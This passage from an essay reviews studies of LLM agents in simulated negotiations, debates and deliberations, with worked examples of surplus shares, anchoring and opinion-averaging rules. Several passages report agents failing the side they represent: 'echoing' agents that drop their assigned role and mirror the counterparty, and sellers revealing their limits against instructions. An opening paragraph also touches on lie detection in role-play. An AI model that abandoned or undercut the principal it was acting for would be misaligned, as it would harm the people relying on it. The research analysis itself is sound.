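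Persuasion is also harder to detect when the model is playing a role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what it consistently says in its ordinary assistant persona when it has no incentive to lie. In the voting example, a detector that recovered this default would reveal the assistant's view of compulsory voting, but the researcher wants to know whether the electrician character changed its mind.

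Even a perfect reading of the agent's original premise might not show whether it was persuaded. Someone who still thinks the Sagrada Familia is in Spain can't consistently say that the capital of its country is Rome, but the electrician can still value free choice and accept compulsory voting, because a blank ballot protects that choice. Finding "freedom" in the hidden layers would therefore fit both an agent that was persuaded and one that had merely given in. To distinguish them, we would need to know whether the agent connects freedom with the blank ballot, which a ranked list of single words doesn't show.

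## Why does an agent concede in a simulated negotiation?

The electrician and the teacher each argued for a claim, and a change of stance was supposed to mean that one of them now saw the question differently. In bargaining, the parties exchange offers, promises and threats to get good terms. A seller that lowers the price of a bicycle may not have changed its beliefs at all. Many negotiations mix arguing and bargaining. For example, a buyer who points out worn gears is arguing about the bicycle's value to pay less.

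A concession is a move toward the other side's terms. To judge one, a researcher needs to know each side's reservation price, the worst price it would accept. Suppose the seller won't take less than $200 and the buyer won't pay more than $260. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. Negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement, and its width, $60, is the surplus the two sides divide. At $215, the buyer gets $45 of the surplus and the seller gets $15. If the buyer's limit were $190, there would be no zone of agreement and both should walk away.

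Suppose the seller opens at $300 and settles for $215. It may have learned about the bicycle's worn gears. It may have accepted less money in exchange for something else it wanted, such as collection the same day. It may lower its price by a fixed amount every turn whatever the buyer does, or the buyer's opening offer of $150 may have pulled its price down. In a long conversation, it may have stopped acting as a seller. Learning about the gears would change its view of what the bicycle is worth, but the other causes might not, and the seller could say "OK, $215 is fair" in any of these cases.

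### A polite slide from 55 to 29.72

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models negotiate a price with a computer program. The researchers knew the program's limit and rules, which the models had to guess. A separate language model put the program's moves into words but couldn't change them.

In one negotiation, GPT-5.4 plays a seller with a limit of 17.8 against a buyer with a limit of 29.7. GPT-5.4 opens at 55 and comes down in small steps. In the sixth round it writes, "I can move to 34.9 to avoid confusion." It thanks the buyer for staying engaged and says it appreciates the movement. Then it accepts 29.72, which is the buyer's limit apart from rounding.

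Zhang and colleagues present this as an example of an "accepter", a style that stays cordial while drifting toward the other side's number. They put the seller's share of the surplus at about zero. But by their own formula, the share is

(29.72 − 17.8) / (29.7 − 17.8) ≈ 1

The seller got the whole surplus. Its earlier prices were all above the buyer's limit, so it gave up no money it could have had by lowering its price. Someone who read only the messages would probably think it had caved in. That description may still fit the model in general, because GPT-5.4 averaged 53.5 percent of the surplus in its deals, compared with 69.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

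The messages don't explain why the seller lowered its price either, since avoiding confusion is hardly a reason to charge less. GPT-5.4 may have worked out the buyer's limit from its offers. The buyer program usually raises each offer by a fraction of the remaining distance to its limit. If it started at 10 and covered half the distance each time, it would offer 19.9, 24.8, 27.2 and 28.5, and an attentive seller could guess that it would stop near 30. Or GPT-5.4 may lower its price a little every round regardless of what the buyer does. A researcher could test this by rerunning the negotiation with a buyer whose limit is 45. If the seller lowered its price by the same amounts despite the higher offers, the second explanation would be the better one.

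### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent makes a strategic concession when it gives up something it cares little about in return for something it values more, which requires some idea of what the other side wants. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can use such knowledge. Agents running on Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, model, delivery date and warranty. A random draw set how much each agent cared about each term. In some runs, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, with advice to use it as leverage.

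In their written reasoning, the agents showed a good grasp of the other side's priorities. Halfway through the negotiation, buyers whose prompts listed the seller's priorities scored above 0.7 out of 1 on naming the top five and the direction of each. These buyers may only have consulted the list, but agents without it also did better than chance, and they had to infer the priorities from the conversation.

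Giving the seller agent the buyer's priorities did little to help it. Cosentino and colleagues scored each agent's result from 0, no better than walking away, to 1, its ideal deal. When the seller had this information, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's loss could be chance, but a seller that used the information well should have gained. The buyer's gain was almost the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

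Sellers usually conceded without getting anything in return. When a seller moved toward what it thought the buyer wanted, it typically gained nothing on its own priorities in the same offer, or lost ground on them. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases, depending on the term. Sellers that gave way on the model or interior didn't get a higher price in return. The average price was within $1,000 of the average when the buyer gave way.

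The prompt may have caused some of these concessions. It told all the agents that making a deal was important, that they should "converge" from the sixteenth turn if an offer was on the table, and that in the final round they should accept anything better than no deal. An agent that conceded late may therefore have been following instructions. However, the prompt also told agents not to give things away without getting something back, and the sellers often did so anyway.

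Cosentino and colleagues then made each agent write a plan before every offer, naming one term to give up and one to demand in return. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15 percent down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal is a sensible trade, but the seller's reverses the increase in the allowance that the buyer had asked for.

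The plans didn't make deals more efficient. The researchers measured how far each deal was from the nearest one that couldn't be improved for one side without hurting the other. When both agents knew each other's priorities, the average distance was 0.053 without plans and 0.058 with them. The average was 0.084 when neither knew the other's priorities, so the agents used that information to find deals that were better for the pair. But an agent that says "I'll give you this if you give me that" isn't necessarily following a strategy.

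### How much the opening number matters

Cosentino and colleagues found that the final price in 123 negotiations over a sedan closely followed the first price that either side proposed and was only weakly related to how much each side cared about price. The program had assigned these priorities at random, so this is fairly good evidence that they had little effect on the price. The evidence that the opening price affected the final price is weaker, because the agents chose their own opening prices. Whatever led an agent to open high may also have led to a high final price.

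In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026), the researchers set a camera seller's opening price at $550 in one set of negotiations and $520 in another. The lower opening price reduced the average final price by $12.50 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the buyer, $14.80 with Gemini 1.0 Pro and $5.40 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. For these models, all of them old, about a fifth to a half of the $30 difference in opening price carried over to the final price.

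A buyer that offers more when the opening price is higher isn't necessarily making a mistake. If it doesn't know the seller's costs, it can reasonably take a high asking price as a sign that those costs are high. A researcher could separate this inference from anchoring, in which a number has an effect regardless of what it indicates, by telling the buyer that a random number generator set the opening price.

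The final terms of a negotiation can also seem anchored to the first offer because both depend on something else. In Liang and Xu's *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a buyer and a seller agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40. When the buyer made the first offer, the correlation between the first and final terms was 0.911 for quantity and 0.862 for payment, so the final terms seem to stay close to the opening offer.

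Buyers opened at about 78 units when demand was high and 42 when it was low. The most profitable quantities are about 80 and 40, because the retail price is twice the production cost. If both sides just looked for a profitable quantity, the first and final quantities would agree even if neither side gave the opening offer any weight. Payments would follow the same pattern because they normally rise with quantity. Separate correlations for high and low demand would be more informative.

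Making the first offer gave little advantage in these negotiations. Buyers got 54.1 percent of the surplus when they went first and 52.8 percent when the seller did. In Oh and colleagues' experiment, two of the three models paid less when the buyer went first, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid slightly more.

### Habits of giving way

Zhang and colleagues included a seller and buyer run by a simple program that ignored everything the other side did. With each offer, the program moved 30 percent of the remaining distance to its own limit. It reached a deal in 99.9 percent of the negotiations where one was possible, more often than most of the language models. But it got only 39 percent of the surplus, while all the models except GPT-4o mini got between 52 and 69 percent. A high rate of agreement is therefore no evidence that agents are responding to each other. Even this fixed rule would produce a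 plausible transcript if a language model wrote the polite messages that went with its offers.

The models also had stable negotiating styles. Zhang and colleagues varied the program's behaviour, for instance by making it more aggressive or more sensitive to the agent's concessions. On average, a model's share of the surplus in its deals varied less than half as much across these opponents as it did between models.

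Liang and Xu found that when copies of the same model negotiated, buyers took an average of 40 percent of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. The payoffs were the same, so part of any seller's concession comes from the choice of model. How much a model concedes also depends on its opponent. As a seller, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 9 percent of the surplus against its own copy, 21 percent against Gemini 3 Pro and 34 percent against GPT-5.2.

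Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared how four small OpenAI models and people bargain. The buyer of a house could pay at most $235,000, and the seller could accept no less than $225,000. People typically settled at the midpoint, $230,000. Two of the models typically settled at $225,000, which gives the buyer the entire surplus. Shah and colleagues see this as a failure to bargain strategically, but the same model played both sides, and as the buyer it got the lowest price the seller could accept. With three of the models, the seller often revealed its limit early, despite instructions not to, and a buyer that then insists on that price is bargaining well.

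Shah and colleagues also fitted a curve to each side's offers to see when it conceded. People made most of their concessions in a short burst, while GPT-4.1 mini's buyers conceded steadily. But the typical negotiation lasted only five or six turns. Many different curves with four adjustable parameters can fit so few offers, so the timing is weaker evidence than the prices.

The researchers then added prompts that gave one side a strong position (a good alternative and little time pressure) or a weak one. The table shows the median price in thousands of dollars.

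| Situation | Expected effect on price | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4o mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advantage stated | | 225.0 | 228.5 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Strong seller | Higher | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak buyer | Higher | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
| Strong buyer | Lower | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak seller | Lower | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |

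GPT-4o mini's price never changed. GPT-4.1 nano's price rose to the buyer's limit whichever side had the advantage, so the extra text affected the deal, apparently regardless of its meaning. With o4-mini, buyers in a strong position paid their limit. Only GPT-4.1 mini showed a hint of the expected pattern. Among the four advantage scenarios, its price was lowest when the buyer was in a strong position.

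Some moves don't even follow a habit. Oh and colleagues describe a GPT-4o mini buyer that offered $480, then $475, then $450, and returned to $480 before agreeing. If a transcript contained only the last two offers, the buyer would seem to have conceded $30.

### When an agent loses its role

An agent may also concede because it has stopped representing its own side. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied agents that abandon their assigned role and mirror their conversation partner. Across more than 2,500 conversations, most of them in transactional settings, the rate of echoing reached up to 70 percent, depending on the model and setting. The rate was 32.8 percent for advanced reasoning models, and more reasoning effort didn't lower it. Echoing emerged as conversations grew longer, at seven or more agent turns. Making agents give structured responses at selected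 points reduced the rate to 9 percent.

If an agent buying a car starts praising the car's mileage and then offers more, it may only be echoing the seller, continuing the conversation in the seller's voice, but a reader could take this for persuasion. Echoing is probably not the main cause of concessions in short exchanges like Shah and colleagues', which ran five or six turns, or Liang and Xu's, which averaged three rounds. Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations could last more than 30 turns, which leaves more room for echoing, although their agents had to end each message with a structured offer.

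Echoing is different from the drift in earlier simulations of partisan debates, where agents moved toward the model's default position. A researcher can tell the two apart by changing the agent's partner. An agent that echoes will take on its new partner's views, while one that drifts toward the default should end up with much the same views whoever its partner is.

### When agents do respond to payoffs

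Agents generally respect their own limits. In a third of Zhang and colleagues' negotiations, no price was acceptable to both sides. Twelve of the 13 models never made a deal in these cases, and the other did so once in 600. In Liang and Xu's study, when the strongest model from each developer negotiated with a copy of itself, it never agreed to a contract that lost money for one side. GPT-4o mini agreed to such a contract in 36 percent of negotiations, mostly because the buyer accepted a price higher than it could expect to earn, so some concessions may be arithmetic errors.

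Liang and Xu also found that agents respond to what they lose by delaying. They told both agents how much of a deal's value each side would keep for every round that passed. An agent that keeps 90 percent loses little by waiting, while one that keeps 40 percent should settle quickly, even on worse terms. In theory, the buyer should get about 91 percent of the surplus when it is the patient side and 13 percent when the seller is. In the simulations, buyers got 71 and 40 percent. The buyer's share changed in the predicted direction, but by less than half as much as the theory predicts.

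Liang and Xu's analysis used four factors to explain how agents divided the surplus: patience, buyer type, who opened and how capable the model was. Together they explained only 15 percent of the variation, and patience accounted for 90 percent of that share. The analysis did not include the developer as a factor, so the differences between developers are part of the unexplained variation.

The clearest response to payoffs came when Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 the limit of the program it was negotiating with. GPT-5 got 56 percent of the surplus when it saw only the program's prices and decisions, 64 percent when it also knew the program's rules, urgency and general attitude, and 97 percent when it knew the limit as well. GPT-4o mini stayed at about 20 percent even with the limit in its prompt. An agent that knows the limit knows almost exactly what to offer, whereas knowing the priorities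 in the car negotiations helps only an agent that can plan a series of trades. This may be why the same kind of information helped in one study and not in the other.

### Finding out what moved the deal

These experiments suggest that a particular concession can be explained by changing one possible cause, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the deal changes. Suppose the bicycle seller came down to $215 after the buyer mentioned the worn gears. Each of the following changes needs many runs.

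- **The opening offer.** The buyer starts at $180 instead of $150. If the final price rises, the opening number had an effect.
- **The private payoffs.** The seller's limit falls from $200 to $150. This leaves $215 acceptable, so any change in the price comes from how the seller bargains. Raising the limit to $240 would be a poor test, since it rules out the old deal and would show only that the agent respects its limit.
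- **The stated reason.** The buyer makes the same offers but mentions an irrelevant fact of the same length, such as the colour of the bell. If the seller still comes down to $215, the gears didn't matter.

Some of the studies tested the effect of language more crudely, by removing it. When Zhang and colleagues' agents could see the program's offers but not its messages, the agents' share of the surplus in their deals rose by about 4 percentage points for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. The messages had no influence on what the program would accept, so the agents that saw them were conceding some of the surplus in response to the wording. When Liang and Xu restricted agents to numbers, the buyer's share rose from 42 to 51 percent for GPT-5 mini but fell for some of Google's models. Language affects concessions, but removing all of it doesn't show whether a good reason has more effect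 than a pleasant tone.

Even if the worn gears turn out to matter, the seller might still think the bicycle is worth $300 and have conceded because it took the remark as a sign that the buyer was about to leave. To help tell whether this happened, a researcher could ask the seller privately, before and after the remark, how much someone else would pay for the bicycle. If its estimate falls along with its price, the remark probably persuaded it that the bicycle is worth less, but if only the price falls, it was probably just bargaining.

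## If simulated opinions move like human ones, is the change explained?

Another way to judge a simulation is to compare how opinions change in simulated and human groups. Recent comparisons mostly find a poor match, and even a good match would not show that the two groups change their opinions for the same reasons.

### Agents and people in the same situation

In *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,788 people in the United States discussing 107 contested topics in groups of four. Each person privately rated a statement such as "Euthanasia can be justified" on a six-point scale. Over three rounds, each wrote public posts and chatted with the other three members in turn, then rated the statement again. The researchers gave language-model agents each person's demographic details, opening opinion and first post, and let the agents continue the discussion.

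The agents converged more than the people did. The standard deviation of opinions within a group fell by 0.08 in people's posts and by 0.18 in the posts of agents running on Llama 3.1 8B. In the private ratings, it fell by 0.10 for people and 0.34 for agents. The difference between people and agents in the posts (0.10) is smaller than the uncertainty reported for either figure (±0.17 and ±0.14), but the difference in the private ratings (0.24) is more than twice as large. The agents also responded more strongly than people to a partner's stance. One person distrusted the mainstream news at the start and still called it biased in the last post. The agent imitating that person said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

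Training Llama on the human messages reduced the private drop from 0.34 to 0.06, much closer to the human figure of 0.10. That doesn't show that the trained model weighs arguments as people do, because an agent that ignored everyone would produce a drop of zero, which is also closer to the human figure than 0.34 is.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) simulated 341 people who had rated political statements, seen other participants' responses and had a chance to revise their ratings. The study correlated the distance between each participant's first rating and the peers' average with the change in that participant's rating. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, and reached 0.55 for the smallest Llama model.

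This measure can exaggerate conformity because the first rating is part of both quantities. Suppose a model answers at random and chooses the lowest rating first. The peers' average will probably be higher, and so will the model's second rating, so the model will seem to have moved toward peers it ignored. The models ran at temperature 1.2, which makes chance variation more likely. They saw their own first rating in the second prompt, which should limit the problem, but only a no-peer control could measure it. The twins were also poor predictors of individual change, since their changes correlated only weakly with those of the people they imitated.

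*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) makes a third comparison, testing whether the same arguments persuade models and people. It uses 3,016 pairs of replies from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion with their reasons and mark the replies that change their view. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other hadn't. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. Their judgments matched the real outcome 54 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

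The models had no information about the posters beyond their posts, and another person might not have done much better, so the low agreement is less informative than the kinds of replies the models favoured. Replies that used different words from the original post were more likely to change people's views but less likely to change the models'. The models also gave appeals to credibility more weight than people did.

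The instruction also affected which errors the model made. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it accepted many replies that had failed and rejected few that had succeeded (37.6 and 8.0 percent of all judgments). When it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, these rates nearly reversed (8.6 and 38.2 percent). The overall error rate hardly changed, so the reversal would not be visible from accuracy alone.

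### Good discussion without the usual result

*Can LLMs deliberate?* (2026) introduces DelibSim, a program in which five agents deliberate on topics that real citizens' assemblies have discussed. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, describes what appear to be the same 1,980 runs in more detail. In a third of them, the agents answered the survey twice without deliberating. In the other 1,320, the discussions averaged 2.94 out of 4 on an automated measure of justification, respect and engagement, compared with 2.98 for a European deliberative poll.

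The outcome measure, the Deliberative Reason Index, tests whether participants who think alike about a topic also want similar policies. Before and after the discussion, participants rate a list of considerations and rank the policy options. For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation for the ratings and another for the rankings. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two. If every pair has a correlation of 0.8 for ratings and 0.5 for rankings, the index is 0.4. If discussion raises the rankings correlation to 0.7, the index rises to 0.8. Participants who disagree about the policies can still score well if they disagree about the considerations to a similar degree.

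The index rose by 0.099 on average in the human assemblies. Agents with instructions on how to deliberate well gained only 0.029 more than agents that just repeated the survey, and the confidence interval included zero. The gain was about 0.24 on a question about a bridge in Fremantle but negative on Swiss healthcare reform.

DelibSim's agents also became slightly less alike, whereas those in DEBATE converged too much. Their starting positions may explain the difference. Each agent in DEBATE began with a real person's opinion, so the groups started with disagreements that could shrink. DelibSim's agents were not given people's opinions, and they had little room to converge because the average distance between their survey answers was 6.5, compared with 18.8 for people.

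In a small pilot, Flechtner gave agents value profiles based on real participants, which raised the starting distance to 27.7. These agents came to agree more about the considerations but no more about the policies. In the human assemblies, agreement rose on both, and it rose more on the policies than on the considerations. Flechtner suggests that the agents adjust their considerations to match their preferences. That should have raised the index, because considerations and preferences would fit together better, but the index didn't improve.

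### Matching people by standing still

Jang and colleagues compared their simulation with a real deliberative poll, held in South Korea in 2017, on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six models, they built 498 agents from respondents' records. Among people who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0 percent before the panel received any information, 59.3 percent after presentations and study materials, and 59.2 percent after a three-day deliberative session.

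After the agents had read short summaries of both sides' arguments, support among two models' agents was statistically indistinguishable from the panel's, at 63.3 percent for GPT-6 Luna and 61.4 percent for Qwen 3.8 Flash. But Luna's agents had started at 69.5 percent and Qwen's at 89.0, so both groups had become less supportive while the real panel became more so. A researcher who compared only the second survey's results would have missed this and judged the simulations successful.

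The agents' opinions stopped matching the panel's once the agents began to talk. Support moved by up to 18 points, and all six models ended with a majority for halting construction. Agents that spoke for three rounds without seeing one another's messages ended within 9 points of those that debated. Reminding each agent of its respondent's original answer brought the final results closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents took the side the reminder gave them.

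As with the ratings in DEBATE, a simulation that barely responds can resemble people whose opinions barely changed. Some people on the panel may also have switched in opposite directions, leaving the average stable. The committee released no individual answers from the later surveys, so even a simulation that reproduced the 59.2 percent couldn't be checked against the people who changed their minds.

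### Two rules for averaging opinions

A researcher can compare the whole path of opinions with a mathematical rule instead of comparing only the start and end. The DeGroot model, described earlier, takes a weighted average of everyone's current opinions. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a pull toward each participant's first opinion:

x(t+1) = SWx(t) + (I − S)x(1)

Here W again holds the weights, x(1) lists the initial opinions, I is the identity matrix, and S is a diagonal matrix of susceptibilities between 0 and 1. A participant with a susceptibility of 1 follows the DeGroot rule, and one with a susceptibility of 0 never changes their opinion.

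Suppose the electrician agent's support for compulsory voting is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the teacher agent's is 0.8. Each weights its own current opinion at 0.75 and the other's at 0.25. Under the DeGroot rule, the electrician's next opinion is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. With a susceptibility of 0.8, the Friedkin–Johnsen rule gives 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.32.

| Round | Electrician, DeGroot | Teacher, DeGroot | Electrician, Friedkin–Johnsen | Teacher, Friedkin–Johnsen |
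|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 0.650 | 0.320 | 0.680 |
| 3 | 0.425 | 0.575 | 0.368 | 0.632 |
| In the long run | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.600 |

The DeGroot pair ends in full agreement, while the Friedkin–Johnsen pair keeps a third of its original difference.

He and colleagues fitted both rules to discussions among five agents about a fictional person called Noah. The discussions ran for 20 rounds, and a separate program scored how positive each message was. The researchers conclude that the agents largely followed the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, except those running on Mistral Large. DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 also followed the DeGroot rule closely.

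This is less surprising given that the agents were instructed to combine opinions. In the Friedkin–Johnsen runs, the prompts also kept each agent's first opinion in view, so they supplied both parts of the rule.

The fitted weights are also a poor guide to who persuaded whom. Once five agents hold similar opinions, almost any set of weights gives the same average. In a group that mixed five models, the DeGroot fit attributed 76 percent of DeepSeek V3's next opinion to Qwen 2.5 and none to its own opinion, while the Friedkin–Johnsen fit attributed none to Qwen and 34 percent to DeepSeek's own opinion. The two fits used separate runs with different prompts, so the influence may really have changed, but a single set of weights can't show whether it did.

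### A pull toward a position nobody stated

Under either rule, opinions stay within the group's starting range. If the electrician and teacher both begin at 0.6, they stay there. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) describes agents whose opinions left that range. Three copies of a model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, then revised their probabilities over five rounds after reading one neighbour's answer. In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above every agent's starting value.

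Pokharel and Dantu explain this by giving each agent a hidden anchor b, a position that attracts it whatever its neighbour says. With one neighbour, the rule is

new opinion = x + α(y − x) + β(b − x)

where x is the agent's opinion, y is the neighbour's, and α and β set the strength of the two pulls. If two agents start at 0.6 with an anchor of 0.9 and β = 0.3, they move to 0.69 and then to about 0.75, although neither ever disagreed with the other.

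A rule with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits better, so the researchers fitted the anchor rule to some runs of each case and used it to predict another run. For Llama, the anchor rule explained 44 percent of the variation in the changes, compared with about 5 percent for the averaging rules. It did no better than the averaging rules for Qwen3-32B and far worse for gpt-oss-20b. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their positive result comes from one model and that they inferred the anchor from the answers without finding it inside the model.

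Opinions can also leave the starting range without a hidden anchor. Two doctors who start from even odds and each reach 70 percent on independent evidence should both move to about 84 percent when they pool it. The agents all read the same symptoms, so they had less to pool, but a neighbour might still have pointed out something an agent had missed. An agent that responded well to reasons could therefore break the averaging rules too.

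Evidence pooling is a less natural explanation for what Jang and colleagues found on their Korean policy questions. On six of seven questions, rooms ended with similar splits of opinion whether they had started unanimous for either side or evenly divided. Some ended with a majority for a side that no agent had held at the start. The final majority was on the side that most of the agents had chosen in the original survey, which suggests that the model's own leaning determined where the discussion ended. This fits the drift in simulated partisan debates that Taubenfeld and colleagues reported in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024).

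### Drift with and without discussion

If the model itself pulls opinions in a particular direction, different models should drift differently, and some should drift without any discussion. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, tested this with ten agents discussing subsidies for electric vehicles, in roles ranging from a rural mechanic sceptical of electric cars to an enthusiastic early buyer. After each of 20 rounds, the agents rated six survey statements, which the researchers combined into a score from −1 to 1. In a control, the agents answered the same survey repeatedly without writing statements of their own or reading each other's.

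The table shows the standard deviation of opinions at the end. It was 0.47 at the start for every model.

| Model | Without discussion | With discussion | Rule that best fitted the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.28 | 0.12 | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.14 | 0.16 | Friedkin–Johnsen |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.35 | 0.21 | Pull toward one common position |
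| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.27 | 0.36 | Pull toward the extremes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | No clear winner |

The Friedkin–Johnsen rule fit best in all five runs for each of the first three models, but discussion affected each model differently. GPT-4.1's agents moved apart when left alone and closer together when they talked. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents converged either way, but more with discussion. Opus 5's agents converged just as much without discussion, even though a rule about social influence describes their discussion well. Discussion may still have changed individual agents' final opinions, since opinions can have the same spread around a different average.

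Stronger roles changed the result for Opus 5. When its agents played committed characters, such as the head of a taxpayers' union opposed to large public spending on principle, all of them kept their assigned sides for 20 rounds without discussion, but only 60 percent did with discussion. GPT-4.1's committed agents all kept their sides in both conditions. Whether Opus 5's agents drifted without discussion therefore depended on how firmly the prompt stated their roles, so a researcher would have to repeat the no-discussion control for each new set of characters.

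### How different causes produce the same curve

Different causes can produce the same opinion curve, as the earlier example shows. Under the DeGroot rule, the electrician moves from 0.2 to 0.35 to 0.425 because it averages its opinion with the teacher's. Now suppose that neither agent reads the other's messages, and each moves half the remaining distance toward a hidden anchor at 0.5 every round. The electrician again goes from 0.2 to 0.35 to 0.425, and the teacher from 0.8 to 0.65 to 0.575. The two explanations give identical numbers in every round, so we cannot use any measure of fit to choose between them.

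Rerunning the simulation with a different starting opinion can show whether averaging or the anchor caused the change. If the teacher starts at 0.6 instead of 0.8, averaging moves the electrician's opinion to 0.30 in the second round, while the anchor still moves it to 0.35.

Even if the rerun favours averaging, it doesn't show why the electrician gives the teacher any weight. The rule uses the teacher's position but not what the teacher says, so it predicts the same change whether the teacher mentions blank ballots or talks about the weather. A fitted weight of 0.25 could mean that the electrician moves a quarter of the way toward any speaker. If half the arguments are good, it could also mean that the electrician moves halfway for good arguments and not at all for bad ones. The electrician is responding to reasons only in the second case. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would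 have to estimate the weight separately for good and bad arguments.

### When prediction may be enough

Someone who only wants to forecast how opinion in a large population will move may not need to know why any individual agent changed, because mistakes about individuals matter less if they cancel out. Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this in *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*. They based 100 agents on Twitter data from the 2022 Italian election, let them use a simulated social network for 21 virtual days, and ran the Friedkin–Johnsen rule for comparison. The average opinions of the party groups often followed similar trends in both, although the agents' opinions tended to jump where the rule produced gradual change.

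Composta and colleagues conclude that such simulations can reproduce opinion change at the level of a population. But they compared the simulated opinions with an averaging rule rather than with Italian voters, and such a rule can behave differently from people. In DEBATE, a fitted DeGroot rule made the opinions in posts converge even more than Llama did, by 0.37 compared with 0.08 for people. When Composta and colleagues compared the agents' replies within their own party groups with the real data, about 91 percent of the correlations weren't statistically significant. Each correlation used only four values, so even a fairly good match could have failed that test.

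The trained models in DEBATE are a better example of prediction without explanation. Their convergence was closer to people's, even for groups and topics absent from the training data. That could be enough to forecast how much four strangers will converge on a new topic if they talk under similar conditions.

Matching how human opinions move wouldn't be enough for a policymaker who wants to know whether mentioning rebates would make rural residents less opposed to a fuel tax. Agents that drift toward the model's default position might forecast the average opinion correctly, but give the same forecast with the rebates left out. To check for this, researchers could have some human groups discuss the tax with the rebate argument and others without it, then see whether the simulation predicts the difference. If it did so for many arguments, both strong and weak, it would be useful for designing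 the tax even if nobody could say how the agents arrived at their answers.

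## Can a simulation be built to record the cause of each change?

In most of the simulations described so far, the stance changes inside a language model, and researchers have to work out the cause afterwards. They can instead keep the stance outside the model and have a program change it by a fixed rule and log every step. Yang and colleagues built such a system, the Belief Engine.

### From a message to a stance

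Before a debate, each agent receives seed arguments, which set its initial stance. The program then handles each new message in five steps.

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims.
2. It labels each claim as supporting or opposing the proposition. Either the model or a smaller classifier then scores the claim's strength from 0 to 1. If the claim closely paraphrases an earlier one on the same side, only the stronger of the two counts.
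3. The program stores all the claims, including those that don't count, so that researchers can look them up.
4. It recalculates the agent's stance from the claims that count.
5. It describes the new stance to a language model, adds some stored arguments and the recent conversation, and asks for a reply.

The model does follow the description in step 5. When another model rated 630 replies, the average ratings correlated with the assigned stances at 0.96.

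The rule in step 4 is

L = Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln(1 + s<sub>i</sub>γ<sub>i</sub>)

S = 2σ(L) − 1

The sum covers every argument that counts. For argument i, p<sub>i</sub> is +1 if it supports the proposition and −1 if it opposes it, and s<sub>i</sub> is its strength. The weight γ<sub>i</sub> is the anchoring setting (a) for seed arguments and the uptake setting (u) for later ones. L is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the proposition. The function σ(L) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−L</sup>) converts L to a number between 0 and 1, and S is that number rescaled to run from −1 (full opposition) to 1 (full support).

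The rule is easier to follow in odds. Each supporting argument multiplies the odds by 1 + sγ, each opposing argument divides them by the same factor, and the stance is S = (odds − 1)/(odds + 1). Suppose the teacher agent starts with three arguments for compulsory voting, each with a strength of 0.8, and its anchoring is 0.7. Each argument multiplies the odds by 1.56, so the odds are about 3.80 and the stance is 0.58. The electrician agent then makes two opposing arguments, each with a strength of 0.9. If the teacher's uptake is 0.4, each argument divides the odds by 1.36, and the stance falls to 0.34. If its uptake is 1.0, each divides them by 1.9, and the stance falls to 0.03. The researcher's choice of uptake therefore determines whether the same arguments leave the teacher a moderate supporter or almost neutral.

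Researchers can also recalculate the stance with an argument left out. At an uptake of 0.4, removing one of the electrician's arguments raises the teacher's stance from 0.34 to 0.47. The result is exact for the arguments already in the log, but if the debate were rerun without that argument, the agents could also say different things afterwards.

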